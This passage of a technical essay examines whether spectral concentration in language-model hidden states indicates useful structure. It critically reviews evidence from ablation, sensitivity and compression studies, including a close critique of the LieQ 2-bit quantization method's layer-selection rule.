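Changing the scale of a coordinate is harmless only if nothing adds noise afterwards, because a small coordinate can get lost in the noise. Rounding adds noise in a quantized model, and Nikolaou and colleagues mention quantization as one way two prompts could end up with the same hidden state.

With noise, there is a direct argument for a spread-out spectrum. A direction with signal variance S and independent noise of variance N can carry at most

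½ log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per token. Let the noise variance be 1 in each of two directions, and let the signals have a total variance of 10. Signal energies of 9 and 1 carry 1.66 + 0.50 = 2.16 bits, while energies of 5 and 5 carry 1.29 + 1.29 = 2.58 bits. If all the energy is in one direction, the figure drops to 1.73. The logarithm flattens as S grows, so a unit of variance adds more to a weak direction than to a strong one. The more concentrated spectrum carries less information here, although a score based on concentration would rank it higher.

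This argument assumes equal noise in every direction. With noise variances of 1 and 7, signal energies of 8 and 2 carry 1.77 bits, while an even split carries 1.68, so some concentration is better. Capacity also includes bits that a task doesn't need. Choosing between "is" and "are" takes at most one bit, and extra capacity doesn't help with that choice.

Noise may still explain how LieQ could work even if concentration does not signal task-relevant structure. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and measured the singular-value effective rank of each unembedding matrix. Some of the smallest models had an extremely low effective rank and performed well before quantization but very badly after it. The pattern was much less consistent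 in the 75-million-parameter models, and it concerns a weight matrix, not hidden states. Still, it suggests that a concentrated spectrum could be a sign of fragility, which would be enough for LieQ's purpose.

### The case for a spread-out spectrum

Garrido and colleagues base RankMe on a limit to what a linear classifier can do. Such a classifier multiplies each representation by a weight matrix and adds a constant. The multiplication cannot raise the rank, and adding the constant raises it by at most one, so representations of rank R give outputs of rank at most R + 1. The Eckart–Young theorem implies that the squared error is at least the energy that the matrix of correct answers has beyond its first R + 1 singular values. With 100 equally common classes and representations of rank 20, this minimum error is 79 per cent of the answer matrix's energy.

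Garrido and colleagues also use Cover's 1965 theorem, which gives the probability that a flat boundary through the origin can separate randomly labelled points. For 20 points in general position, the probability is 1 per cent in 5 dimensions, 50 per cent in 10 and 99 per cent in 15. They conclude that the best possible training accuracy rises with rank and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

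However, a large squared error does not necessarily mean low accuracy. If 100 classes are spaced evenly around a circle and each has a weight vector pointing at it, choosing the class with the largest dot product classifies everything correctly with rank 2. But neighbouring classes are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would mix them up. As in the capacity argument, extra dimensions are valuable mainly because they make the classes more robust to noise.

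Another problem is that the theorems concern ordinary rank, whereas RankMe is an effective rank. Garrido and colleagues describe RankMe as a smooth measure of rank and infer that a higher value means better training performance if both models come from the same training method. But stretching the weak directions of a matrix until its spectrum is flat raises RankMe to its maximum without changing the matrix's ordinary rank or what a linear classifier can fit. This rescaling undermines their inference as well as the case for concentration.

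The best defence of RankMe is therefore its practical record. Garrido and colleagues used it to choose settings such as the learning rate for image models. The chosen models' ImageNet accuracy was on average less than half a percentage point below that of models chosen using labels. The usual fault in these experiments was collapse into too few directions, which effective rank is well suited to detect.

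Arputharaj and colleagues point out that effective rank counts every high-variance direction, including those that do not help distinguish classes. They therefore expected it to detect collapse reliably but not to suffice as a measure of quality. They compared several label-free measures on 260 image models and six datasets. Intrinsic dimension, which they estimated from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours, predicted accuracy most reliably, but its reliability depended on the architecture and the training objective.

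### When each reading can hold

Both readings can be right, depending on whether a representation has fewer or more strong directions than the task needs. If it has too few, it will fail to separate things that the task requires it to separate, and spreading the spectrum should help. If it has more than enough, the extra directions hold variation that the task does not need, so a model can shrink them without hurting performance on the task and may gain some protection from noise. A collapsed image model has too few strong directions, while an untrained language model, whose hidden states can spread over hundreds of directions, may well have more than it needs.

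Kulkarni and colleagues similarly suggest that low rank may be enough for classification or clustering, while open-ended tasks may need high rank to support varied outputs. They also warn that effective rank "captures only the distributional spread of the singular value spectrum", and that training settings can change it independently of performance. In their models, larger batches consistently raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, but the loss improved only up to a certain batch size and then worsened. Among the 4-million-parameter models, those with a loss of around 6.5 had effective ranks between 10 and 80 per cent of the maximum.

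Nobody knows how many directions ordinary text requires. Without that number, a researcher can explain any result after the fact, describing a drop in rank as "compression" if the model performs well and as "collapse" if it performs badly.

### An experiment with a known number of dimensions

In *Beliefs in Feedback* (November 2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using an artificial task for which they could calculate the required dimensions exactly. The paper provides the best controlled support for inferring task-relevant structure from a concentrated spectrum.

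The data come from two automata that exchange messages. Each has five hidden states, and at every step it moves to a new state and sends the other automaton one of three symbols. Its current state and the symbol it has received determine where it moves, apart from a little noise. The symbol it sends indicates only which of three groups its new state belongs to, again with some noise.

To predict the symbols as well as possible, an observer has to track the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. These probabilities are called a belief state. An observer who sees the symbols of both automata knows every message that passed between them, so uncertainty about one automaton remains independent of uncertainty about the other. The observer can therefore keep two separate lists of probabilities, one covering 5 states and the other 15. The 15 states combine the second automaton's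 five states with the three symbols it might have sent last. The probabilities in each list add up to one, so the lists contain 4 + 14 = 18 free numbers.

An observer who sees only one automaton's symbols has to guess the other's messages. What one automaton probably did then depends on what the other probably sent, so two separate lists of probabilities no longer suffice. The observer needs a single list covering all 75 combinations, which has 74 free numbers. Many of these hardly vary in practice, but the best predictor is still more complex than when both sets of symbols are visible. By exact calculation, 8 principal components cover 95 per cent of the belief states' variance when both sets are visible, compared with 18 to 22 when only one is.

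Ehrlich and colleagues generated five random versions of this system. For each version, they trained one transformer on both sets of symbols (x and y), one on x alone, and one on y alone. All 15 models had four layers and 120-dimensional hidden states. Each came within 0.005 nats of the lowest achievable loss for its own data, so poor training cannot explain the differences between them. The table shows how many principal components are needed to account for a given share of the variance in the exact belief states and in the hidden states after the last layer.

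| Components needed | x and y | Only x | Only y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief states, 95% | 8 | 20–22 | 18–22 |
| Hidden states, 80% (mean) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Hidden states, 95% (mean) | 16.0 | 28.0 | 26.6 |
| Hidden states, 95% (range) | 10–21 | 12–42 | 23–34 |
| Hidden states, 99% (mean) | 44.8 | 61.6 | 57.8 |

At the 95 per cent threshold, the model trained on both sets of symbols needed fewer components than either partly informed model in every version of the system, a total of ten comparisons. If the three models in each version were interchangeable, the probability of this result would be 1 in 243.

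A related experiment supports the same interpretation. Ehrlich and colleagues arranged several automata in a ring, with each passing its symbol to the next. For three, four and five automata, the number of components in the hidden states was within one of the prediction for separate lists. A single joint list would have required 19, 52 and 124 components at the 95 per cent threshold. With three automata, models with 60-, 120- and 240-dimensional hidden states gave similar results, so the number of components depended far more on the data than on the network's width.

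These results show that a concentrated spectrum can arise when a model finds a simple way to break down its problem, but not that a more concentrated layer holds more of the information needed for a task. The partly informed models also solved their tasks almost perfectly, and the exact calculation shows that their best predictors require the extra dimensions, so those dimensions are not noise or redundancy.

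The result also depends on the energy threshold. At 80 per cent, the three kinds of model needed about six components each, and their ranking varied between versions of the system. The fraction of energy in the top six components would therefore hardly distinguish them. At 95 per cent, the difference in one version was only 10 components against 12.

Ehrlich and colleagues call the raw count "a loose upper proxy" for the dimension of the belief states, since the fully informed models used about 16 components when 8 would have been enough. They add that such counts cannot detect features in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Comparisons between different versions of the system can also mislead. One fully informed model needed 21 components, while a partly informed model from another version needed only 12. The difference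 between fully and partly informed models was consistent only when both were trained on the same underlying system. Two such models are much more closely matched than two layers of a language model.

Variance was also an unreliable guide to which directions mattered. In other experiments, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one automaton in the hidden states and checked whether the model's predictions changed accordingly. Probes sometimes relied on low-variance directions that reflected the belief but had little effect on the output. The replacement worked well only when the researchers estimated how each belief was encoded in the hidden states as a whole, instead of reversing the probe.

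## Whether the model uses its high-energy directions

A top-k energy fraction weights each direction by its share of the energy. The fraction makes sense as a measure of useful content only if the model relies most on the directions in which its hidden states vary most. Researchers can test whether it does by deleting directions or pushing hidden states along them and recording how the output changes.

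### Equal use, unequal variance

The cleanest test uses a network whose features are equally important by design. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small four-layer networks to report two yes-or-no features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were ones. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists, reading them from the same last hidden layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50 per cent of that layer's variance, and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

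The low-variance feature also affected the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states for "yes" and "no" and added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the chosen answer on every list and left the other answer unchanged unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller change. When they kept only the top two principal components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, and it needed at least four components to do better. Removing the top components instead hurt accuracy more on the easy answer.

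Part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features came from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half. A linear classifier could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy, so training did little to make it readable.

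Transformers trained on letter sequences showed similar biases, with simpler features explaining more variance just before the output. The bias reversed in some image networks, which represented shape more strongly than colour although colour was easier to learn.

Variance may be a better guide to which features matter in language models, because the features they learn are not equally important in training. A distinction that comes up in every sentence affects the average loss more than a rare one, and frequent features also took up more variance in these experiments. Variance can matter for later learning too. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using labels that both features predicted well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature.

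### Deleting the leading directions

Li and colleagues removed the top 10 or 50 principal directions in six language models, or kept only those directions, and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions.

| Model | Intact | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 23.2% | 32.4% |
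| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the leading directions never changed accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points. Keeping only the top 10 lowered every model's accuracy below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

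The table shows that the models need the weaker directions but can answer these questions without the 50 strongest. Li and colleagues conclude that the models need the full spectrum, which goes further than this result. The columns for kept directions are also less informative than they look, because these models have at least 2,048 dimensions and keeping any 50 is a severe cut. SciQ may hide some damage as well, because the model only has to rank four answers, and an error that shifts all four scores equally doesn't change the ranking.

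Perplexity can remain high even when the retained directions hold nearly all of the variance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, two of 768 directions hold 90 per cent of the residual stream's variance after the third block. Keeping only the top 8 directions between blocks 3 and 8 preserved about 95 per cent of the variance but gave a perplexity of 3,441. Keeping 256 directions instead of 64 raised the preserved variance only from 99 to 99.9 per cent but cut perplexity from 524 to 145.

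*Variance Is Not Importance* proposes that a direction's importance equals its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. This formula is reasonable for small changes, but it doesn't explain these results, because the paper also reports that sensitivity is roughly the same in all 768 directions. Importance would then be about as concentrated as variance, with the top 8 directions holding about 95 per cent of it.

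Extreme tokens are probably a bigger reason that a projection can keep most of the energy and still raise perplexity. Suppose one token in a hundred has a hidden state with such a large norm that it supplies 99 per cent of the energy. Keeping only that state's direction preserves that 99 per cent but erases most of the information in the other 99 tokens. Perplexity is computed from an average over all tokens, so it would rise.

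### An effective rank for the output's sensitivity

Instead of starting from variance, one can ask which directions affect the prediction. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, do this for one text and one position at a time. They first record the model's probabilities p for the next token. If they then change the hidden states at some layer by a small amount δ, the probabilities shift to p′. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, gives the size of the shift. For small changes it is approximately

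KL(p, p′) ≈ ½ δᵀKδ, where K = JᵀFJ

J contains the rate at which each vocabulary token's score changes with each coordinate of the hidden states. F is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. F maps an equal increase in all scores to zero and gives little weight to very unlikely tokens.

A small change to the hidden state affects the prediction most along the eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues, and has almost no effect along those with eigenvalues near zero. The effective rank is the participation ratio of K's eigenvalues, the same formula used for activations. Here, however, each eigenvalue measures how strongly the output changes after a step of fixed size along its eigenvector, regardless of how far hidden states usually move in that direction.

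Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, the first with variance 9 and sensitivity 0.01, and the second with variance 1 and sensitivity 1. The participation ratio is 1.22 for the variances and 1.02 for the sensitivities. Both values are close to 1 because there is roughly one dominant direction, but that direction is the first coordinate for variance and the second for sensitivity. Multiplying variance by sensitivity gives 0.09 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, so the second accounts for 92 per cent of the average effect on the output with only 10 per cent of the variance.

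Sensitivity alone is also an imperfect guide. Rescaling a coordinate and undoing the change in the next layer changes both effective ranks but not the model's predictions. The coordinate's variance and sensitivity change in inverse proportion, so their product stays the same.

Mudarisov and colleagues tested ten models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They made random changes of equal size to the hidden states, either within the most sensitive directions or within the remaining ones. Changes within the most sensitive directions shifted the next-token distribution by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the output. The sensitivity-based effective rank rose gradually with depth but stayed far below the width of the hidden states.

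The first result is partly true by construction, because the researchers chose the sensitive directions for their effect on the output. It mainly confirms that the approximation works for changes of the size they used. A more independent test used the eigenvalues to decide how much to compress each layer. In several small and medium models, including Gemma 2B and OLMo-3 7B, this raised perplexity less at moderate compression than compressing every layer equally. The advantage was smaller in some Llama and Gemma models.

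The low effective rank is also partly a mathematical consequence of having few plausible next tokens. If a model gives "is" and "are" a probability of one half each, only the difference between their scores matters, so K has at most one non-zero eigenvalue. With m plausible next tokens, it has at most m − 1. Other sentences usually involve other tokens and directions, so each prediction can depend on a few directions while the model needs many more across a whole corpus. This is consistent with the damage in GPT-2.

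### Whether the sensitive directions have high variance

The comparison by Mudarisov and colleagues does not settle this, since a high-variance direction could belong to either group. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a direct test, which pushed hidden states at layer 11 by 5 per cent of their median length. Pushes along the top eight variance directions changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.12, a fifth as much as random pushes did. Pushes along directions chosen for their effect on the output changed it strongly.

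In the Pythia and Qwen models tested there, by contrast, the directions with the most variance were roughly those that most affected the output. The final layers of these models had participation ratios of 113, 23 and 31, so no single direction dominated. Across all the model families, preserving the output required many directions, with no clear cut-off. Variance may therefore be a fair guide to which directions the model uses when the final layer's spectrum is spread out, but a poor one when a few directions dominate.

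*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares the main variance axes with the direction that favours the predicted token. In instruction-tuned models, the angle between them at the final layer was about 73, 82 or 81 degrees, depending on the set of prompts. The paper interprets this as a separation that keeps unrelated variation out of the token scores. But almost any two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction makes an angle of about 89 degrees with any given axis. The measured angles show a small overlap, but they don't show that the model separates the directions more than chance would.

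### Where concept directions lie

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) looked for the directions of 27 concepts in 17 language models. They represented each concept with 4 to 228 pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as verb form, meaning or language. For each pair, they subtracted one word's final-layer hidden state from the other's, then averaged the differences to get the concept's direction v.

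They then measured how v is distributed over a set of axes uᵢ. The share of its energy along axis i is

Eᵢ = (v · uᵢ)² / ‖v‖²

The axes are the principal directions of the vocabulary vectors in the unembedding matrix, not of the hidden states, so a "high-variance" direction is one along which the vocabulary vectors are large. A unit step along axis uᵢ changes the tokens' scores, and the average squared change equals that axis's eigenvalue, apart from a small constant that Acharya and colleagues add for stability. The ranking is therefore closer to a measure of direct influence on the output than to a top-k energy ranking of activations.

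"Anti-concentration" means that a concept's energy accumulates more slowly than the variance does as one adds axes, starting with those of highest variance. On average, the axes needed to capture half of a concept's energy covered 92.6 per cent of the variance. Acharya and colleagues also plotted cumulative energy against cumulative variance and measured the signed area between the curve and the diagonal. The area was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.282.

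A random direction also gives a negative area, because its energy is spread evenly over all axes while the leading half of the axes hold about 76 per cent of the variance. Random directions are therefore a fairer baseline. Concepts lay further towards the weak axes than random directions did in 13 of the 17 models; the exceptions were the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. The average difference in area was −0.082, much smaller than the headline figure.

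Subtracting vocabulary vectors instead of hidden states gave the opposite result. In four models, these differences aligned more with the strong axes, with areas of 0.05 to 0.10, while differences between random word pairs had areas of −0.07 to −0.12. The same concept can therefore lie along strong axes in the vocabulary and weak ones in the hidden states.

To test what the two ends of the spectrum do, Acharya and colleagues split each concept direction into parts along the top and bottom 10 per cent of axes. They added one part or the other to the hidden states at four layers and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. For each of five models, the table gives the strongest difference among the settings they considered interpretable.

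| Model | Steering strength | Perplexity rise, top axes | Perplexity rise, bottom axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 5.6% | 5.1% |

The difference was statistically significant in every model except Mistral. Acharya and colleagues excluded any combination of model and strength in which either part raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent, a limit they chose after running the experiment. This left 13 of the 30 combinations, which they counted as interpretable. One excluded combination, Qwen2.5-3B at strength 20, showed a large effect in the opposite direction, with the bottom part raising perplexity by about 197,000 per cent and the top part by 82 per cent.

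The usual pattern is partly expected from the choice of axes, since a step along the top axes has a larger direct effect on token scores. The pattern shows that these directions can disturb the output, but not that they hold more of the information the model needs. Acharya and colleagues also leave open whether steering along the bottom axes changes the intended concept as effectively.

They trained classifiers to identify parts of speech in English sentences using either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance axes. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top tenth of the axes holds 32 per cent of the vocabulary variance and the bottom tenth holds 2.1 per cent. Accuracy was 62.8 per cent with the top axes and 57.6 per cent with the bottom ones, so a fifteenfold difference in variance corresponded to a difference of only about five percentage points in accuracy. Six of the eight models did better with the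 top axes, but the two Qwen 2.5 models did better with the bottom ones.

### Dominant directions that support the computation

These results do not show that every dominant direction can be safely deleted. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of variance along the leading direction at each layer of Pythia-160M, using centred hidden states from 88 articles. That share is 5 per cent at the embedding, 21 per cent at layer 1 and 93 per cent at layer 3. It stays above 87 per cent until layer 8 and is 6 per cent after the final normalisation. In three untrained copies, it never exceeds about 5 per cent. Subtracting an untrained baseline would therefore give layer 3 a gain of almost 0.9 in top-1 energy.

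High-energy directions can be vital to a model. Mingjie Sun and colleagues showed in 2024 that setting a handful of massive activations to zero makes Llama 2 models almost useless, whereas fixing them at their average values does almost no harm. A fixed value is the same for every text, so it carries no information about any particular one, but it preserves the enormous difference between the extreme token and the others, and with it the concentrated spectrum. The model depends on the presence of a large, nearly constant vector, which supports its attention sinks.

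This also explains how a direction can be essential even though small pushes along it hardly matter. A push of 5 per cent of the median hidden state's length is tiny for a token whose hidden state is hundreds of times as long as the median, and removing the whole component is a far larger change. Deletion can also show that the model depends on a component that never varies, which can be missed by testing only whether the output responds to small changes along the direction.

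The model's dependence on massive activations comes from how it was trained, since models trained with other forms of normalisation perform about as well without such large activations. In a model that does depend on them, a layer that creates massive activations could have a highly concentrated spectrum, and removing that layer could greatly damage the model's performance. Spectral concentration and the damage from removal would then agree even if the layer's leading direction contained no information about the text.

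## Whether the measures pick out the layers that matter

LieQ depends on this kind of agreement between concentration and damage. Xiao and colleagues claim that a model most needs the layers whose outputs training has concentrated most, and they use this to decide how many bits each layer gets.

### Choosing one layer to protect

Quantization rounds each weight to one of four allowed values at 2 bits and one of sixteen at 4 bits. The rounding errors at 2 bits can ruin a model.

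To find out which layers matter, Xiao and colleagues measure the layer-removal loss on four collections of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, written instructions and conversations with an assistant. The losses vary widely, from about ten to about a million in the smallest Qwen3 model. They then compare the losses with the relative drop in compactness from a random projection to the trained one. In the 2026 version, they report a Spearman correlation above 0.8. Such a correlation would be useful because measuring removal loss takes a separate run of the model for every layer, while the spectral score needs only one run.

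The selection rule follows from the correlation. It ranks the layers by their average relative drop and gives the top m layers 4 bits and the others 2. For a model with L layers and a budget of b bits per weight,

m = L(b − 2) / 2, rounded

The main experiments protect one layer (m = 1). Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so protecting one raises the average by 2/36 of a bit, to about 2.06 bits per weight. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2. "Best rival" is the best 2-bit result among the other methods tested on that model.

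| Model | Unquantized | LieQ, about 2 bits | Best rival, 2 bits | LieQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.9 | 36.19 | 23,800 | 26.02 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.7 | 23.48 | 655 | 20.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.64 | 18.48 | 39.71 | 18.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.71 | 11.46 | 1,800 | 10.72 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 14.53 | 331 | 13.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.80 | 9.78 | 538 | 9.21 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.23 | 8.15 | 31.52 | 7.24 |

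These are large gains. A perplexity of 18.48 is 35 per cent above the unquantized value for Qwen3-4B, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falls only from 68.3 to 63.9 per cent. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave perplexities of 592,000 and 13.8 million for the same model, both worse than the roughly 152,000 that uniform guessing over Qwen3's vocabulary would give.

### How much of the gain comes from the ranking

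A comparison with collapsed models cannot show that LieQ chose the right layer. Testing the choice requires a run with the same quantizer but a different layer at 4 bits, such as a random layer, the lowest-ranked layer or the first layer. Xiao and colleagues report no such run, and none with every layer at 2 bits.

They varied the number of protected layers, always choosing the highest-ranked ones. The table shows average percentage accuracy on reasoning tasks.

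| Layers at 4 bits | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 43.2 | 42.7 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 46.4 | 46.5 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 56.6 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 57.9 |

Accuracy barely changes as more layers are kept at 4 bits. LLaMA-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so in the last column the whole model is at 4 bits, yet its accuracy is just 3.2 percentage points higher than with a single protected layer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that protecting one well-chosen layer is enough. The numbers fit that conclusion, but they fit equally well if 2-bit quantization did little harm and the choice of layer hardly mattered. They also suggest that large models spread importance evenly over their layers, so extra protection helps little. This doesn't explain why the curve is so flat for Qwen3-0.6B, the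 model in which they say a few layers stand out most.

There is some reason to suspect the quantizer. Xiao and colleagues name GPTQ and AWQ as possible methods for the 4-bit part, but do not say what they used for the 2-bit layers, which make up nearly the whole model. Different 2-bit methods give very different results even when no layer is protected. On five reasoning tasks, LLaMA-2-7B averages 40.5 per cent with GPTQ, compared with 52.2 for QuIP# and 57.3 for AQLM, which are both designed for very low precision. LieQ reaches 60.7 and the unquantized model 64.5. Switching from GPTQ to AQLM raises the average by about 17 points, while LieQ's lead over AQLM is about three.

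The memory figures add to the uncertainty. LLaMA-7B occupies 12.68 GB at 16 bits, so at 2.05 bits it should occupy about 1.6 GB, or a little over 2 GB if the embeddings stay at 16 bits. The reported figure is 4.32 GB, which is closer to what a 4-bit model needs. No bit width is given for the speed test, so it may have used another configuration.

It is also unclear whether the spectrum determined which layers were protected, since LieQ's perplexities are the same as in the 2025 preprint, where the score included layer-removal loss. The quantization results are good evidence that a model can remain usable at about 2 bits per weight, but weak evidence about spectral concentration.

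### Two measures that seem to disagree in sign

The relative drop in compactness and the gain in top-k energy should usually have the same sign, and Xiao and colleagues say that they track each other closely. In their figures, however, the two appear to have opposite signs at most layers. For LLaMA-2-7B, the energy gain seems to lie between about −0.8 and −0.4, while the plotted compactness is positive and reaches about 350. (If these are differences between effective ranks, they cannot describe single heads as the formula specifies, because one attention head in this model has only 128 outputs.)

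Effective rank and top-1 energy can give opposite results on whether training concentrates the energy. Suppose the random output has 70 per cent of its energy in one direction and 1 per cent in each of thirty others, while the trained output splits its energy equally between two directions. The energy effective rank falls from 5.1 to 2 because the tail of the spectrum is gone, which indicates more concentration. The top-1 energy falls from 0.7 to 0.5 because the top of the spectrum is flatter, which indicates less.

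The difficulty is the size of the numbers. An energy gain of −0.4 means that the random output has at least 40 per cent of its energy in its top k directions. Neither version of the paper gives k, but suppose it is 10. With 512 tokens, the energy effective rank is then highest when the ten directions share 40 per cent equally and the other 502 share the rest, which gives

exp(0.67 + 0.4 log 10 + 0.6 log 502) ≈ 205

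An effective rank of at most 205 cannot fall by 350, so either the plotted difference is reversed (trained minus random) or the effective rank was computed from unsquared singular values, as in the preprint's formula. With unsquared values the maximum is about 467, so a fall of 350 is possible.

If the plots show trained minus random, training spreads the spectrum at most layers by both measures. The layers with the highest removal loss would then tend to be those where the spectrum spreads most, so the correlation with the relative drop, as the paper defines it, would be negative, and the rule would pick layers from the wrong end of the ranking. If the plots show unsquared values, the correlation may well be as reported, but "energy concentration" misdescribes it, because the leading directions lose energy. Even the sign of LieQ's central correlation is uncertain without a table of signed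 values for each layer, which would settle the question.

### What a correlation of 0.8 is worth

Even if the coefficient's sign is right, it appears in one sentence, without a breakdown by model, dataset or type of projection. In the preprint, the removal losses came from 100 passages in each length range, but the spectral measures came from a single representative passage. This may matter less than it seems, because each model's curves look similar across the four text collections. That similarity, though, could mean that the score mostly reflects a layer's position in the network.

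Xiao and colleagues note that shallow layers tend to matter most. They link this to earlier work on "super weights", individual weights in certain early layers that produce extreme activations and whose removal severely damages the model. If the damage from removing a layer falls with depth, it will correlate with anything else that falls with depth, including the number of layers remaining. They do not test whether compactness predicts anything beyond what depth already predicts.

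*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) does make such an adjustment, but for a different outcome. It compares spectral measures with AUC, a standard score for how well two classes can be told apart, at every layer of five language models. Once a smooth trend with depth and the effect of overall activation size were removed, effective rank and normalised spectral entropy retained almost no correlation with AUC, with means over thirty curves of −0.046 and 0.076 respectively. The paper's own measure reached 0.216. These results do not refute LieQ, because AUC is not removal loss.

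A measure that doesn't use a spectrum can also correlate strongly with the damage from removing a block. *GatePrune* (2025) ranks the 40 self-attention blocks of LLaMA-13B by a norm calculated from their query and key weights, without running any text through the model. The Spearman correlation between that norm and the rise in perplexity after removing each block was 0.85.

Spearman correlation is also a poor guide to a rule that uses only the top of the list. Take a model with 28 layers, like Qwen3-0.6B, and suppose that a score orders 27 of them perfectly but places the most important layer 27th. Its rank is off by 26 places and 26 other layers each move up by one, so the squared differences add up to 26² + 26 = 702. The coefficient is

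1 − 6 × 702 / (28 × (28² − 1)) = 0.81

A correlation above 0.8 is therefore compatible with missing the one layer that LieQ most needs to find.

Removing a layer also affects a model differently than rounding that layer's weights. A rounded layer still does roughly what it did before, so a model that fails without a layer might still work well when that layer has small errors. Neither version of the paper reports the direct test, which would be to quantize one layer at a time to 2 bits, record the rise in perplexity, and correlate that rise with the spectral score.

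### Important layers and compressible layers

Independent support for the direction of LieQ's claim comes from Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Swift-SVD*. Their method compresses a model by replacing each weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, which restricts the layer's output to k directions. If Y is the matrix of original outputs, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the smallest possible error is

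√(σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …)

Squaring this and dividing by the total energy gives 1 − E_k. For this kind of compression, the top-k energy fraction is therefore exactly the share of the output's energy that remains after keeping only k directions. It measures how easily the layer's output can be compressed, but not how much that compression would degrade the rest of the model's computation.

Qi and colleagues computed the singular-value effective rank of the outputs of seven weight matrices in each layer of Mistral-7B and compared it with a standard score for the layer's contribution to the model. Layers with higher scores tended to have lower effective rank. They did not subtract an untrained baseline, so the finding concerns concentration itself rather than a change due to training.

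Their practical conclusion is more complicated than LieQ's. A low effective rank makes an important layer cheap to approximate, while its importance makes any error expensive. They therefore treat the two as competing signals and combine them in one score,

importance^α × log(e + error)^(1−α)

where the error is the one above for a fixed k. With α = 0 only the error counts, and with α = 1 only the importance. They don't settle on a value in advance. They compress the model under eleven values of α and keep whichever version does best on validation data.

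Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *HiSVD* that layers with similar information capacity can have singular values that decay very differently, with more redundancy in the tail for some layers than for others. Methods that allocate space by importance alone do not account for this difference. *HiSVD* first sets each layer's budget by its capacity, then reduces that budget where the tail is redundant.

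Effective rank can hide the same difference. A spectrum with its energy split equally among five directions has an energy effective rank of 5, and the earlier spectrum, with 70 per cent of its energy in one direction and 1 per cent in each of thirty others, has 5.1. Keeping five directions preserves all the energy of the first but only 74 per cent of the second. Two such layers would rank next to each other by effective rank but need very different treatment.

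The spectra of a model's weights predict some kinds of compression damage. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, compressed Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of many sizes and tried to predict the loss of accuracy from formulas that include stable rank. The best results came from multiplying the average stable rank by the fraction of parameters kept. Across four compression methods, the highest correlations between predictions and outcomes on held-out cases were 0.89 for attention weights and 0.84 for feedforward weights. With plain truncation, the best formulas reached only 0.47 and 0.30, and the best overall correlation for perplexity was 0.09. The fraction of parameters kept measures how severely each model was compressed, so it would account for part of the damage by itself. The study also compares whole compressed models, so it does not test whether stable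 rank can pick out a layer.

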